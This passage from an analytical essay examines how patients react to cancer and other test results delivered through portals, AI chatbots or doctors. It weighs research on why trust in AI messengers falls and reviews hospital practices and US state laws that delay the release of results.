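The survey may also understate the worry, because Vanderbilt sent it just after an appointment or other visit, when many patients had probably talked to a clinician and felt better. Only about one in five people completed it. Still, 79.5% of those who had become more anxious planned to look at their next result immediately, so most of them apparently preferred a worrying result to waiting.

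In *Repeated Access to Patient Portal While Awaiting Test Results and Patient-Initiated Messaging*, a study of 290,349 patients, people refreshed the portal while waiting for about a quarter of their results. Ross and colleagues put the share at 39% for highly sensitive tests. They distinguish the distress of serious news, which nobody can prevent, from the distress of not knowing what a phrase means or when someone will call. A chatbot can help explain the phrase but can't tell patients when to expect the call.

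Some patients, including some with cancer, would have preferred a delay before seeing their results, according to the review *Communicating blood test results in primary care*. A photo caption in Reynolds's essay *The diagnosis came before the doctor called* (2026) mentions a survey of more than 2,400 cancer patients, most of whom preferred to hear a diagnosis from their doctor rather than a portal. This preference is compatible with wanting immediate access, because people can want to hear from a doctor and still not want to wait.

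### When the doctor agrees with the chatbot, and when they disagree

A patient who has already asked a chatbot can compare its answer with the doctor's. The 34-year-old in Antalya found that the two usually matched, which increased her trust in the chatbot, though she still trusted her doctor more.

Patients may also trust their doctor more when AI agrees with the doctor. For *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) interviewed 48 people in China who had asked AI about their symptoms, and then surveyed 546 others. One interviewee with stomach pain suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI and the doctor both gave recent meals as a more likely cause, and the patient accepted the diagnosis more readily and trusted the doctor more. AI also helped people understand their doctors' reasoning after rushed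 appointments, which made some of them less suspicious of overprescribing.

The survey fits this account but is weaker evidence. On five-point scales, each extra point for agreement between AI and doctors was associated with 0.15 points more trust in doctors, and each extra point for understanding the doctor with 0.20 points more. Ding and Wang didn't adjust for age, education or health. The AI conversation and the doctor's visit could also be about different illnesses, so the survey mostly measured general impressions. Someone who thinks well of both AI and doctors would score highly on everything.

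Small disagreements usually led patients to ask questions or see another doctor, and they could be useful. A patient with a gum infection learned about irrigation from AI, asked for it when the dentist suggested pulling the tooth, and got it.

One patient trusted a doctor less after the doctor and AI seriously disagreed. AI suggested that the patient's radiating pain could be shingles, but the doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination, which may well have been sensible. A second doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and nobody found anything wrong with the breast. The patient hadn't given up on doctors and still needed one to settle the question.

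This is only one case, and the survey didn't ask about disagreements. The case does fit the Penn State experiment, in which people found a doctor more credible when an AI agreed. But people usually can't tell whether the doctor or the chatbot is right, so a doctor could also lose trust by correctly contradicting a chatbot.

A chatbot and a doctor reading the same biopsy report will probably agree that the patient has cancer, because the pathologist has already stated the diagnosis. They are more likely to disagree about how long the patient will live or which treatment is best. A chatbot that has seen only the report might give an average survival figure, and the doctor would then have to explain why it doesn't apply to this patient.

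### False reassurance

Patients are more likely to call the doctor when they are frightened than when they are reassured. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development of the perceived AI–physician consistency and trust scale for cardiology*, use the term "false-reassurance anchoring" for cases where a patient describes symptoms, gets a list of possible causes, and takes the most harmless one, such as acid reflux instead of heart disease, as a reason to stay at home.

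The researchers, who work in an intensive care unit in Nantong, China, describe patients with heart failure who had warning signs, such as breathlessness when lying down, for days or weeks before they deteriorated. Their families said that a chatbot had attributed the symptoms to reflux, the menopause or nervous exhaustion and had advised rest. Heart failure often worsens over days, so patients have time to consult a chatbot repeatedly while they could still get treatment.

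Yan and colleagues call these "unsystematic clinical observations rather than study data". Their study produced a 12-item questionnaire about trust, which ten experts have rated but no patient has yet tested. Intensive care staff also see only the failures, because patients whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor in time wouldn't end up there. Ding and Wang interviewed people who said AI had persuaded them to see a doctor in time. One had hoped a problem would go away until AI advised going to a major hospital.

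The observations therefore show that false reassurance is plausible, but not how common it is. In a test that Yan and colleagues cite, ChatGPT overestimated the urgency of 38.7% of emergency cases and underestimated it in 13.7%. Current models may do better, but underestimating urgency is the more dangerous error, because staying at home with heart failure can be fatal, while a needless trip to hospital wastes an afternoon.

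For cancer, the risk of false reassurance is probably greatest before the biopsy. The woman in Antalya who found a lump asked for both the good and the bad possibilities, but someone else might have stopped reading after the good ones. A scan report can also leave room for hope. Liz Salmi, who co-wrote the paper by Ross and colleagues, has a brain tumour, and one of her scan reports contained the phrase "suspicious for tumor progression". A chatbot could accurately explain that "suspicious" doesn't mean certain, and a patient could still take far too much comfort from that.

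### A chatbot now or a doctor later

Patients in Antalya took their reports to chatbots without any encouragement from the hospital, which seems to contradict the surveys. People in the MedStar focus group strongly disliked the idea of a virtual human giving a new diagnosis. This could mean that people object to AI in theory but are happy to use it when they are ill.

Surveys usually offer a choice between a chatbot and a doctor without mentioning the wait, but a patient who opens a report in the evening can have the chatbot now or the doctor in a few days. Salmi would prefer to hear her scan results from her oncologist face to face, but would "absolutely not" wait 24 hours or longer for that. She was talking about reading results in a portal, not about chatbots, but someone with the same priorities could choose the doctor in a survey and the chatbot at home.

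The patients could also ask the chatbot in the evening and still keep their appointment with the doctor, whereas the virtual human in the focus group's scenario replaced the doctor. They may also have been comparing the chatbot with an internet search rather than with a doctor, as Ding and Wang suggest people often do. In Ding and Wang's survey, people rated their trust in doctors as a source of health information at 3.82 out of 5, AI chatbots at 3.66 and search engines at 3.26. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, about 40% of the patients who answered a question about looking for more information had searched the internet after seeing their results. Many of these patients would probably use a chatbot today.

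The case of the woman who uploaded her biopsy report is especially weak evidence that patients will accept a cancer diagnosis from AI. She asked the chatbot what the terms meant, and may not have expected cancer. She was willing to have it explain a report, but that doesn't show she would have chosen to get this news from it.

Still, these patients trusted the chatbots to some extent. The woman with the biopsy report relied on the chatbot's reading when she made her appointment. The patient who couldn't sleep must have at least half believed what she had read. Both seem to have thought the chatbot reasonably competent. That doesn't mean they thought it cared about them, and the man with stomach cancer said outright that a machine has no feelings.

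A hospital could test how much of the chatbot's appeal is speed by promising a random half of patients a call from a doctor within an hour of releasing each result. If far fewer of these patients than of the other half used a chatbot before talking to a doctor, the other half were probably using it mainly to avoid the wait. If the two shares were about the same, patients presumably wanted something else from it, such as privacy or time to take in the news before talking to anyone.

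## Why trust falls: the explanations compared

The man with stomach cancer in Antalya expected a machine to get the facts right but state them bluntly. Another patient might doubt the facts, or want to know who will be there next week if the treatment goes badly. A hospital would need a different remedy for each concern, so it matters which of them lowers trust.

Four of the main explanations concern AI itself. People may think it can't account for their individual circumstances, fear its errors more as the stakes rise, discount its sympathy, or miss having a person who is responsible. Another explanation is that people may think less of anyone who brings bad news, in which case doctors lose trust too.

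The best way to tell these explanations apart is to check whether bad news widens the gap in trust between a doctor and an AI. All the explanations about AI predict that it does, while dislike of the messenger predicts that the gap stays the same or even narrows.

### A machine that treats everyone alike

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge use the term "uniqueness neglect" for the worry that AI is worse than a human at accounting for a person's own characteristics and circumstances. They tested it in experiments published in 2019 as *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*. In one, 40% of people enrolled for a health assessment when a human would do it, but only 26% when an equally accurate computer would.

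In another study, people chose among three providers that differed in type (human or AI), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and price ($20, $40 or $60). *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2020) reports that provider type mattered most in these choices, with accuracy a close second and price a distant third. Being an AI lowered a provider's appeal score by 30 points on average, but this effect varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 52. If the effects roughly follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of people would have picked the AI over an equally accurate human at the same price.

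Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. The result about other patients is the best evidence for uniqueness neglect, because people who resisted AI for making too many mistakes should have resisted it for other patients too. However, people may also just worry less about other people's health. The result about doctors is weaker evidence, since a doctor also gives the patient someone to blame.

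Robertson and colleagues' US experiment is similarly ambiguous, because the personal interview that made the AI clinic more popular was with a human counsellor.

A survey in Denmark and France suggests that another factor is also involved. In *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, respondents rated a human doctor and a medical AI that could diagnose COVID-19, on scales from 0 to 1.

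| | Denmark, doctor or AI | France, doctor or AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neglects what is unique about me | 0.47 or 0.52 | 0.69 or 0.70 |
| Trust | 0.76 or 0.56 | 0.85 or 0.63 |
| Share who chose each | 90% or 10% | 91% or 9% |

French participants thought the doctor and the AI about equally neglectful, yet they trusted the doctor far more, so uniqueness neglect can hardly explain the gap. It may matter more for illnesses where patients expect individual treatment, which COVID-19 mostly isn't. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis that fits this reading. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it more capable than a human and saw no need to personalise the decision, and were averse to it otherwise.

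If uniqueness neglect drives the reaction to bad news, it should matter more for a prognosis than for a diagnosis, because a survival figure is an average over other people, while a biopsy report describes the patient's own tissue. Some patients in Antalya did complain about lists of terrible possibilities that took no account of their own case. However, the Mayo surgical patients trusted their surgeon's avatar even though some found it too general. People also trust family doctors less even when the doctors use AI only for administration, which hardly depends on what is unique about a patient.

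### Aversion that grows with the stakes

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is as good or better. If this aversion grows with the stakes, people should accept an AI's opinion about a rash more readily than one about a tumour.

Longoni and colleagues ran the same experiment on three medical services of differing gravity. Participants compared a human with an AI on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the AI. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, drew attention to the scores when the AI had the better record:

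| Service | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Triage of a possible emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Surgery to implant a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

People preferred the better AI every time, even for heart surgery. The AI surgeon was the most popular of the three AIs when its advantage was slight and the least popular when its advantage was large, so aversion doesn't rise consistently with the stakes. But these were separate experiments, and the surgery experiment gave complication rates instead of accuracy rates. These differences could easily hide a modest effect of the stakes.

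Pezzo and Beckstead took Longoni and colleagues to be claiming that people always prefer a human provider. Longoni and colleagues replied that they had claimed only a reluctance that price and performance can outweigh. That seems right, but their claim that people are less sensitive to performance when one of the providers is an AI is doubtful. According to Pezzo and Beckstead, the original analysis showed no interaction between accuracy and type of provider. Better accuracy seems to have raised the AI's score about as much as a human's, but the AI started from a lower score.

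Other evidence conflicts on whether the stakes matter. Severity greatly affected willingness to use a chatbot in the British stigma study, but it didn't affect the choice of an AI clinic in Robertson and colleagues' experiment. When Reis and colleagues tested advertisements, ratings of the doctor's competence fell from 3.85 with no mention of AI to 3.71 for administrative AI, 3.66 for diagnostic AI and 3.58 for AI that helped with treatment. That is the order you would expect if the stakes mattered, but the differences between the three uses weren't significant.

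I think the bigger problem is that aversion to an algorithm's judgement doesn't explain why people object to an AI delivering the news.

The MedStar focus group objected far more to a virtual human delivering a physician's diagnosis than to AI reviewing images. The explanation implies the opposite, that people should mind software that reads a scan more than software that passes on a doctor's decision.

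### Sympathy from something that cannot care

The focus group may have felt a lack of concern. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people received supportive replies about their own emotional situations. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. If they suspected that the human had used AI, they rated the replies lower.

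The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. This is what you would expect if people discount sympathy from a machine, because a machine can show it has understood a problem without feeling anything about it. The studies are also closer to a consultation than most label experiments, since the people who rated the sympathy were the ones it was meant to help.

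Chatbot users explain the discount in much the same way. Almost all participants interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) regarded AI's empathy as a programmed imitation. One said a chatbot "can mimic empathy, but it can't actually have empathy". Participants still saw some value in the imitation, and one found it comforting to pretend the empathy was real.

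*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a much smaller discount. In the first experiment, 641 people read advice for a friend whose relationship might be ending. Labelling the advice as AI-written had no significant effect on any rating, although the researchers set a strict threshold (p < .01) and the effect on overall quality would have passed the usual one (p = .038). The label's effect was also not largest on ratings of whether the author seemed to share the friend's emotions, where a discount on sympathy should show most clearly. In a second experiment with 500 people, the AI label lowered those ratings slightly (d = 0.21).

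The readers in these experiments may have cared so little about the source because the relationship that was ending wasn't their own. If so, a patient who has just heard bad news should discount an AI's message more than a stranger rating it would.

But even someone in distress may benefit from a chatbot. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarises an experiment in which people who knew who had replied to them felt equally heard by an AI and by a human. The AI's replies were better, which offset the effect of knowing they came from an AI. The paper also describes 25-minute conversations that helped people whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human. Perhaps putting a painful experience into words helps even if the listener can't care.

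The idea that people discount sympathy from an AI explains their preference for humans better than it explains their lower trust in AI. According to the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people still prefer human empathy, even when they have rated AI's higher or have to wait for a human. Most earlier experiments couldn't show this preference because they assigned people a source, as *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* notes. This fits the German survey of five formats, in which bad news clearly strengthened the preference for a doctor but didn't clearly widen the gap in trust.

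If AI's lack of concern were also the main reason people trust it less, labeling advice as AI should lower ratings of empathy more than ratings of reliability. In the label experiments on medical advice, both ratings fell by similar amounts. People may have based both on a single overall impression, but the result is not evidence that lack of concern is the main problem.

### Nobody to answer for the error

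Yan and colleagues summarize the philosopher Hatherley as arguing that an AI may deserve reliance but not trust, because trust requires goodwill and moral responsibility. You would be annoyed if a thermometer you relied on was wrong, but you would feel betrayed if your doctor hid a test result from you. On this view, patients who don't trust a chatbot aren't making a mistake, however accurate it is.

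One reply is that people can trust something that has no motives. Trust may only mean relying on something without checking it every time, while knowing that it could fail, and a patient can rely on a machine in that way. Another reply is that people who trust a machine really trust the humans behind it. The Mayo patients, for example, may have trusted the surgeon whose team approved the avatar's answers.

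These replies are adequate for a question about surgical drains but weaker for a cancer diagnosis, because a patient who relies on a chatbot without checking it still has nobody who owes them an explanation, and the humans behind it may be strangers at a software company. But Hatherley's argument is about whether AI deserves trust, so it explains low trust only if patients share his view. Some patients may share it. In Boston, many neither agreed nor disagreed that AMIE was honest and trustworthy, as you might expect if they found the question odd.

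In a hospital, somebody is usually responsible. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) quotes guidance from the UK's General Medical Council on doctors who let a colleague take a patient's consent. The doctor remains responsible for making sure the patient has had the necessary information, with time and support to consider it. Allen and colleagues argue that a chatbot could sometimes do this job better than the junior doctors who often do it now. In one study they cite, nearly 90% of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology had obtained consent without knowing enough about the risks. Not every legal system would allow a chatbot to do this, since Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled against a neurosurgeon who had left part of the explanation to an assistant.

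Formal responsibility doesn't seem to be what patients are looking for, however. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 US adults which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis:

| Arrangement | Trusted most by |
|---|---|
| The doctor alone | 62.8% |
| The doctor first, then AI to confirm | 26.7% |
| AI first, then the doctor to review and confirm | 7.8% |

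A doctor is responsible for the diagnosis in all three cases, so the wish for someone to blame can't explain these differences. People seem to want the doctor to do the thinking. Among Kirchberger's respondents, 81% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely too much on AI, although the sample came from a commercial panel and was mostly men with fairly high incomes. Some German participants had a similar worry, that an AI's suggestion would sway the eye doctor.

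Much evidence shows that a doctor's involvement makes people more willing to accept medical AI, but little of it isolates the effect of responsibility. Michigan Medicine's *The algorithm will see you now?* reports that having a clinician present made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit with AI, while better accuracy made them up to 32.5% more likely. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration and certification also helped, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. A clinician can catch errors as well as answer for them, and official approval suggests that the software works. In Robertson and colleagues' experiment, the odds of choosing the AI clinic rose by 25% when the family doctor said they had been recommending it to all their patients. That recommendation could carry weight because the doctor was vouching for the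 clinic, but it also made the clinic the easy choice.

For bad news, the more important part of responsibility is probably staying with the patient afterwards. A pathologist has already confirmed the cancer, so there may be few errors left to answer for, but somebody has to arrange the treatment and take the call when the patient panics at the weekend. In the French trial, a doctor joined the chat, which may partly explain why patients trusted Mo's information about as much as a doctor's. None of these experiments varied whether someone would stay with the patient.

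### Thinking worse of whoever brings the news

Doctors also lose trust when they bring bad news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) describes eleven experiments in which people disliked innocent bearers of bad news. In the simplest, a research assistant drew a number to decide whether a participant won $2, and a colleague read it out. Participants who lost liked the colleague less than winners did, although the colleague had no control over the draw.

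*“Shooting the messenger” is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes a study in which participants imagined a nurse telling them whether a skin biopsy showed cancer, while a second nurse was there to book the next appointment. When the news was bad, they liked the first nurse less but did not like the second any less.

John and colleagues think that people try to make sense of bad luck by suspecting the person closest to it, such as the messenger, of bad motives. Participants who lost a bet on the number of words in a newspaper headline thought that the researcher who told them the result had hoped they would lose. People disliked the messenger more when the news was unexpected, and less when they knew the messenger meant well.

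A trial with cancer patients also measured trust, which is different from liking. Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015), in *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, showed 100 people with advanced cancer two videos of about four minutes, in which actors played a doctor and a patient. Each doctor made five empathic statements. One doctor explained that there were no further treatments, while the other said vaguely that treatment might be possible if the patient grew stronger.

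| Patients' view of the doctor | More optimistic | Less optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 63 | 39 |
| Able | 73 | 50 |
| Preferred | 57 | 22 |

This is a large fall in trust with no AI involved, although the patients were watching someone else's consultation. Dislike of the messenger may explain only part of the fall. A doctor with nothing left to offer is less useful to a patient, and some patients may have thought the bleaker message meant the doctor had given up too early.

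Dislike of the messenger could explain why trust in the German survey was lower for bad news than for good news, whatever the format. It can't explain why people trusted digital formats less overall, or why trust was also lower for embarrassing subjects, which need not involve bad news.

An AI might escape some of the blame for bad news. If people dislike messengers because they suspect their motives, they have less reason to dislike a messenger without motives. Bad news would then reduce trust in doctors more than trust in AI, and the gap in trust between them would narrow.

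### Why people take a bad price better from an AI

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek found a similar pattern among customers in *Bad News? Send an AI. Good News? Send a Human*. Customers who got a worse offer than they expected were more satisfied, and more likely to buy, if it came from an AI. When the offer was better than expected, they responded more favourably to a human. In Stone's press release about the study (2022), Garvey explains that people see neither selfishness nor kindness in a machine, so they don't punish it for a bad offer or reward it for a good one.

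Giving an AI human features can bring back suspicion of its motives. The American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* warns that making an AI more humanlike can put customers off when it brings unexpectedly bad news. If the same is true in medicine, patients should react worse to a grave diagnosis from an avatar than from a chatbot. The volunteers in Heidelberg found the two about equally stressful, but nobody asked them whether they suspected the avatar's motives.

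A diagnosis differs from a price in ways that probably matter. Someone chose the price and profits from it, so customers have good reason to suspect a human seller. Patients rarely think their doctor wanted them to have cancer, and most expect the doctor to be on their side. Replacing a doctor with an AI therefore removes a motive people value, rather than the profit motive they dislike in a salesperson.

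Patients also need more from the messenger than customers do. A customer who dislikes a price can walk away, but a patient with cancer needs help for months. And a diagnosis, unlike a quoted price, can be wrong, so the patient has to judge whether the messenger is competent.

The results from shops could still apply to medical news of a decision that the patient may resent, such as a cancelled operation or an insurer's refusal to pay. Pew's survey gives little support for this, since deciding insurance claims was the task that the fewest people would leave to AI, but Pew asked about making the decision, not announcing it. Duhachek also objects on ethical grounds that companies could use AI to overcome people's reasonable resistance to a poor offer. An insurer could similarly use it to get a patient to accept a refusal that they ought to appeal.

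### How well each explanation fits

| Explanation | Gap between doctor and AI when the news is bad | Findings that fit | Findings that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness neglect | Wider, mainly for prognosis | Resistance disappears when care is personalised or for someone else | French trust gap without a gap in neglect; doctors who use AI for administration lose trust |
| Aversion that grows with the stakes | Wider | British ratings of chatbots for severe problems | AI clinic equally popular for leukaemia and sleep apnoea; people accept AI that reads scans |
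| Discounted sympathy | Wider, mainly when the patient needs comfort | Same replies comfort people less with an AI label; preference for a doctor grows | Label lowers reliability about as much as empathy |
| Missing responsibility | Wider, unless a clinician stays involved | Equal trust when Mo's doctor joined the chat | Doctor alone preferred to AI with a doctor's review |
| Dislike of the messenger | Same, or narrower if people blame machines less | Cancer patients trusted the bleaker doctor less | Lower trust in digital formats overall and for embarrassing subjects |

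More than one of these explanations probably applies, and their effects could offset each other. Suppose bad news makes patients discount an AI's sympathy, which lowers their trust in it by 10 points. Suppose it also makes them dislike the messenger, which lowers trust in a doctor by 10 points but doesn't affect trust in an AI. The gap in trust between the AI and the doctor would stay the same, and a researcher who found no interaction might conclude that neither effect exists.

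An experiment could test whether patients object to an AI's judgement or its delivery by separately varying who makes the diagnosis and who tells the patient. If people mainly fear that a machine will make errors or fail to account for their individual case, they should object to an AI diagnosis even when a doctor delivers it. They should object to an AI delivering a doctor's diagnosis if they mainly miss human concern. To test whether patients discount sympathy from an AI, researchers could remove the sympathetic sentences from half of the messages and see whether the AI label reduces trust less in those messages.

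Testing the responsibility explanation requires a different comparison. One group would learn that a doctor had approved the AI's message, another that the same doctor would call the next morning and manage the treatment, and a third would hear nothing about a doctor. If trust rose only in the second group, patients would be looking for someone to continue their care more than for someone to blame.

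To test whether people dislike whoever delivers bad news, researchers would have to present good, neutral and bad news under both a doctor's and an AI's name, using the same words and channel. They should measure trust in the messenger's competence and goodwill separately, because bad news might reduce trust in a doctor's goodwill but not in a chatbot's, where trust was already low.

Such a study would have to be large. A researcher needs about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that an AI label lowers trust by 0.3 standard deviations. The researcher needs about 1,400 to have the same chance of detecting that the loss is 0.3 standard deviations larger for bad news than for good, because this means comparing two differences, each measured in only half of the sample. If the loss is 0.15 standard deviations larger, the study needs about 5,600.

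## Designing who tells the patient what

Hospitals have to decide what to do with tonight's biopsy reports without waiting for a study of 5,600 people. The existing evidence supports some practical rules, although most of it comes from people who weren't ill, and every rule uses up someone's time or goodwill.

### Sorting by the test, not the result

A hospital has to recognise which conversations are grave before it can reserve them for clinicians. The British survey of chatbots supports reserving them, since people were much less willing to use a chatbot for severe problems. The evidence on trust offers weaker support, because nobody has shown that bad news lowers trust in AI more than trust in doctors.

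A hospital could choose which results to hold for a phone call by what they show or by which test the doctor ordered. Sorting by what they show seems more precise, but if only cancers wait for a call, a patient whose last three results appeared within the hour can guess why the fourth hasn't. Sorting by test avoids this because everyone who has a breast biopsy waits for a call. However, people with benign results then wait longer to find out, and clinicians have more calls to make.

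Software could do some of the sorting, but the evidence for it is thin. The review *Communicating blood test results in primary care* found no randomised trials of ways to improve how patients get results. It found one non-randomised study, with a high risk of bias, of a record system that flagged critical results for US doctors. With the flags, doctors acted appropriately on more abnormal results, with less work. Handler (2024), in *Can AI Deliver Compassion?*, describes a Stanford system that picks out urgent messages from patients who may be in crisis. It cut response times from 9 hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. Both systems brought problems to clinicians' attention faster, but neither determined whether a patient would hear from a person or from software, a choice in which a mistake could do more harm.

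### Asking the patient before the test

A doctor can take the Invitation step of SPIKES early by asking, when ordering the biopsy, "If this turns out to be cancer, do you want to see the report as soon as it's ready, or hear it from me first?"

Patients differ in how they want to receive results, so it is worth asking who should tell them what. Many of those interviewed for *Factors Associated With Portal and Telehealth Uptake and Use* found waiting for a clinician more worrying than seeing a result. But a cancer patient in a Canadian hospital, interviewed for *What are you afraid of?*, wanted results posted only after a talk with a doctor, because then "seeing the results isn't as scary anymore".

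Few US patients remember being offered this choice, and Richwine and colleagues found that people with less education or weaker digital skills were less likely to have been offered it. Putting the choice in the portal's settings would probably miss the same people, so a clinician should ask patients aloud.

Asking the patient takes a minute or two of the appointment and requires a record system that can act on the answer. Patients also need an easy way to change their minds, since someone who chose to wait may regret it by the second evening. The federal guidance *FAQ Topics* (2022) gives two examples of delays that patients request, an agreed three days or a wait until the clinician has reviewed the result. But in December 2025 the government withdrew a proposed exception that would have given such delays a stronger legal basis. Hospitals now have to rely on guidance that lacks the force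 of law, according to Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update*.

### Labels, names and tone

California has a rule for AI-written clinical messages, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1339.75* (2024) reproduces in full. It applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. A letter or email must begin with a disclaimer that AI generated it. A chat or video must display the disclaimer throughout, which would include a conversation with an avatar, and an audio message must give it at the start and the end. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Messages about scheduling and billing are exempt. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed the rule as existing law in August.

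The law requires no disclaimer if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message. This exemption suits drafts that a clinician has heavily edited, but it sets no standard for how carefully the clinician must read. A clinic could avoid the disclaimer by having a clinician skim each message. Most Americans want to know when AI explains a lab result, and they probably would still want to know if a clinician had skimmed the explanation.

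A clinic could go further than the law and write "Dr Lee used AI to draft this message and checked it" every time. In the label experiments, mentioning AI lowered ratings slightly, but that seems better than having the patient find out later. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Naming Dr Lee is useful mainly if the patient can reach Dr Lee. Mentioning a doctor on the label didn't raise ratings of the advice, whereas the doctors who joined the chat in the French trial probably helped maintain trust. But the named doctor has to take the calls and some of the blame.

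Tone matters too. Healthcare in Europe's *Pushy AI chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments* describes a University of Surrey study of Asa, an AI receptionist that invites patients over WhatsApp to book cervical screening. The researchers interviewed patients at a North London surgery and surveyed 300 people eligible for screening. Patients who liked Asa called it "friendly" and "not forceful". Several said they could more easily discuss matters such as cancelling because of their period with Asa, which presents as female, than with a male receptionist.

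However, many found it intrusive when Asa messaged them again within 24 hours, and they described "Let's book you in" as aggressive. Many also became suspicious when Asa invited them to chat "as if I am a real person". Friendliness seems to help as long as the software doesn't pressure people or obscure the fact that it is software.

Booking an appointment is very different from hearing a diagnosis, so the study can't show which tone suits bad news. But a notice that a result is ready works much like a reminder. "Your biopsy result is here, open it now!" would push a patient to read the result immediately, even in a public place such as a bus.

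### When the software should hand over

A chatbot should hand the conversation to a clinician when the content is grave or the patient is distressed. The text can trigger the handover for grave content, for example when a patient uploads a pathology report or asks how long she has to live. Distress is harder to detect, because a patient who stops typing may be crying or may have just stepped away.

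Nobody has good evidence on how well automatic triggers work. The Boston trial couldn't test whether software would detect when to stop a chat, because the supervising physicians never had to stop one. But a few patients raised subjects that the researchers had tried to exclude, which shows why a trigger is necessary.

A handover can also break the news by itself. "I'd like a doctor to talk to you about this report" is a fair warning of the kind SPIKES recommends, but in SPIKES the doctor gives the facts a few seconds later. If the chatbot says this on a Friday evening and the doctor calls on Monday, the patient spends the weekend with only the warning. A handover rule therefore needs a time limit and somebody on duty. These requirements are its main burden, and a hospital that can't meet them shouldn't let the chatbot discuss such reports at all.

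### Laws that delay the result

Amanda Whatley told Virginia legislators that she had learned from an app that her daughter was dying of leukaemia, according to Woods in the Virginia Mercury. Virginia has since become one of at least four states that restrict how quickly patients can see such results online (Code of Virginia, *Disclosure of laboratory test results*, 2026). The others include Kentucky (Kentucky Legislature, *Laboratory tests*, 2022), Texas (Texas Legislature, *S.B. No. 922*) and California (FindLaw).

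| State | Cancer results covered | Earliest electronic release | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | Pathology and radiology reports reasonably likely to show cancer | 72 hours after the result is final | The provider releases it sooner |
| Texas | Same | The third day after the date it is final | None |
| Virginia | Same | 72 hours after the result is final | The patient asks, the provider chooses to, or the record system can't hold it separately |
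| California | Tissue tests and scans that reveal new or recurrent cancer | After a health professional has discussed it aloud with the patient | None for cancer |

California's law is the strictest. A health care professional must first discuss the result with the patient, so a chatbot or avatar in the portal can't meet the requirement. Even after that conversation, the result can go online only if the patient asks for it and the professional thinks it suitable. The law also applies different rules depending on what the result shows, so a careful patient could infer something about the result from a delay.

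The Texas and Virginia laws are weaker than they look because nobody is liable for failing to comply. Virginia's liability clause protects hospitals that don't comply, although *Virginia's EHR law*, a summary from the College of American Pathologists, describes it as protecting hospitals that do.

Delays required by state law don't count as information blocking under the federal rules, because the definition excludes anything the law requires. That protection ends when the state's delay period does. Elsewhere in the US, the federal rules apply in full. Patients and others had filed more than 2,500 complaints under them by July 2026, according to Reed Smith, although the government hadn't publicly penalised any provider.

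Doctors' organisations want results to be delayed for longer or in more cases. AMGA (2025), which represents US medical groups, asked the government to let clinicians hold sensitive results for up to 72 hours and to count emotional harm as a reason for delay. The American Medical Association's *States move to give patients more control over test results* describes a model bill that the association has drafted for other states.

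The public may not support delaying results. A Colorado bill would have delayed cancer results by three business days unless the patient or provider wanted them sooner. It passed the state Senate by 29 votes to 5. At the House hearing, the state's medical and oncology societies supported it, while all four people who spoke only for themselves opposed it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-162* (2026). The Assembly's *Sensitive Test Results in Health Care* (2026) records that the committee postponed the bill indefinitely three days later. Four witnesses are weak evidence, but their opposition is consistent with the surveys in which nearly all patients wanted immediate access. Federal policy is also moving towards faster access. Scripps News' *Getting your medical records could soon be faster under new HIPAA rule* (2026) reports a November rule that will let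 Americans get their records sooner.

### A cancer biopsy at six on a Friday evening

Suppose a pathologist finalises a report of invasive breast cancer at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and the patient's surgeon is away until 9 a.m. on Monday. AMGA's members report similar cases. The hospital could release the report at once, release it with an AI explanation, or hold it until the surgeon calls.

| | Release at once | Release with an AI explanation | Hold until the surgeon calls |
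|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the result | Minutes | Minutes | 63 hours |
| Wait for the surgeon | 63 hours | 63 hours | 63 hours |
| Distress | A weekend alone with the diagnosis | The same, with fewer baffling words | A weekend of not knowing |
| Understanding | Depends on the reader | Probably better for terms, doubtful for prognosis | She can ask questions, but may forget the answers |
| Workload | Worried messages over the weekend | Perhaps slightly fewer messages | A planned call on Monday |

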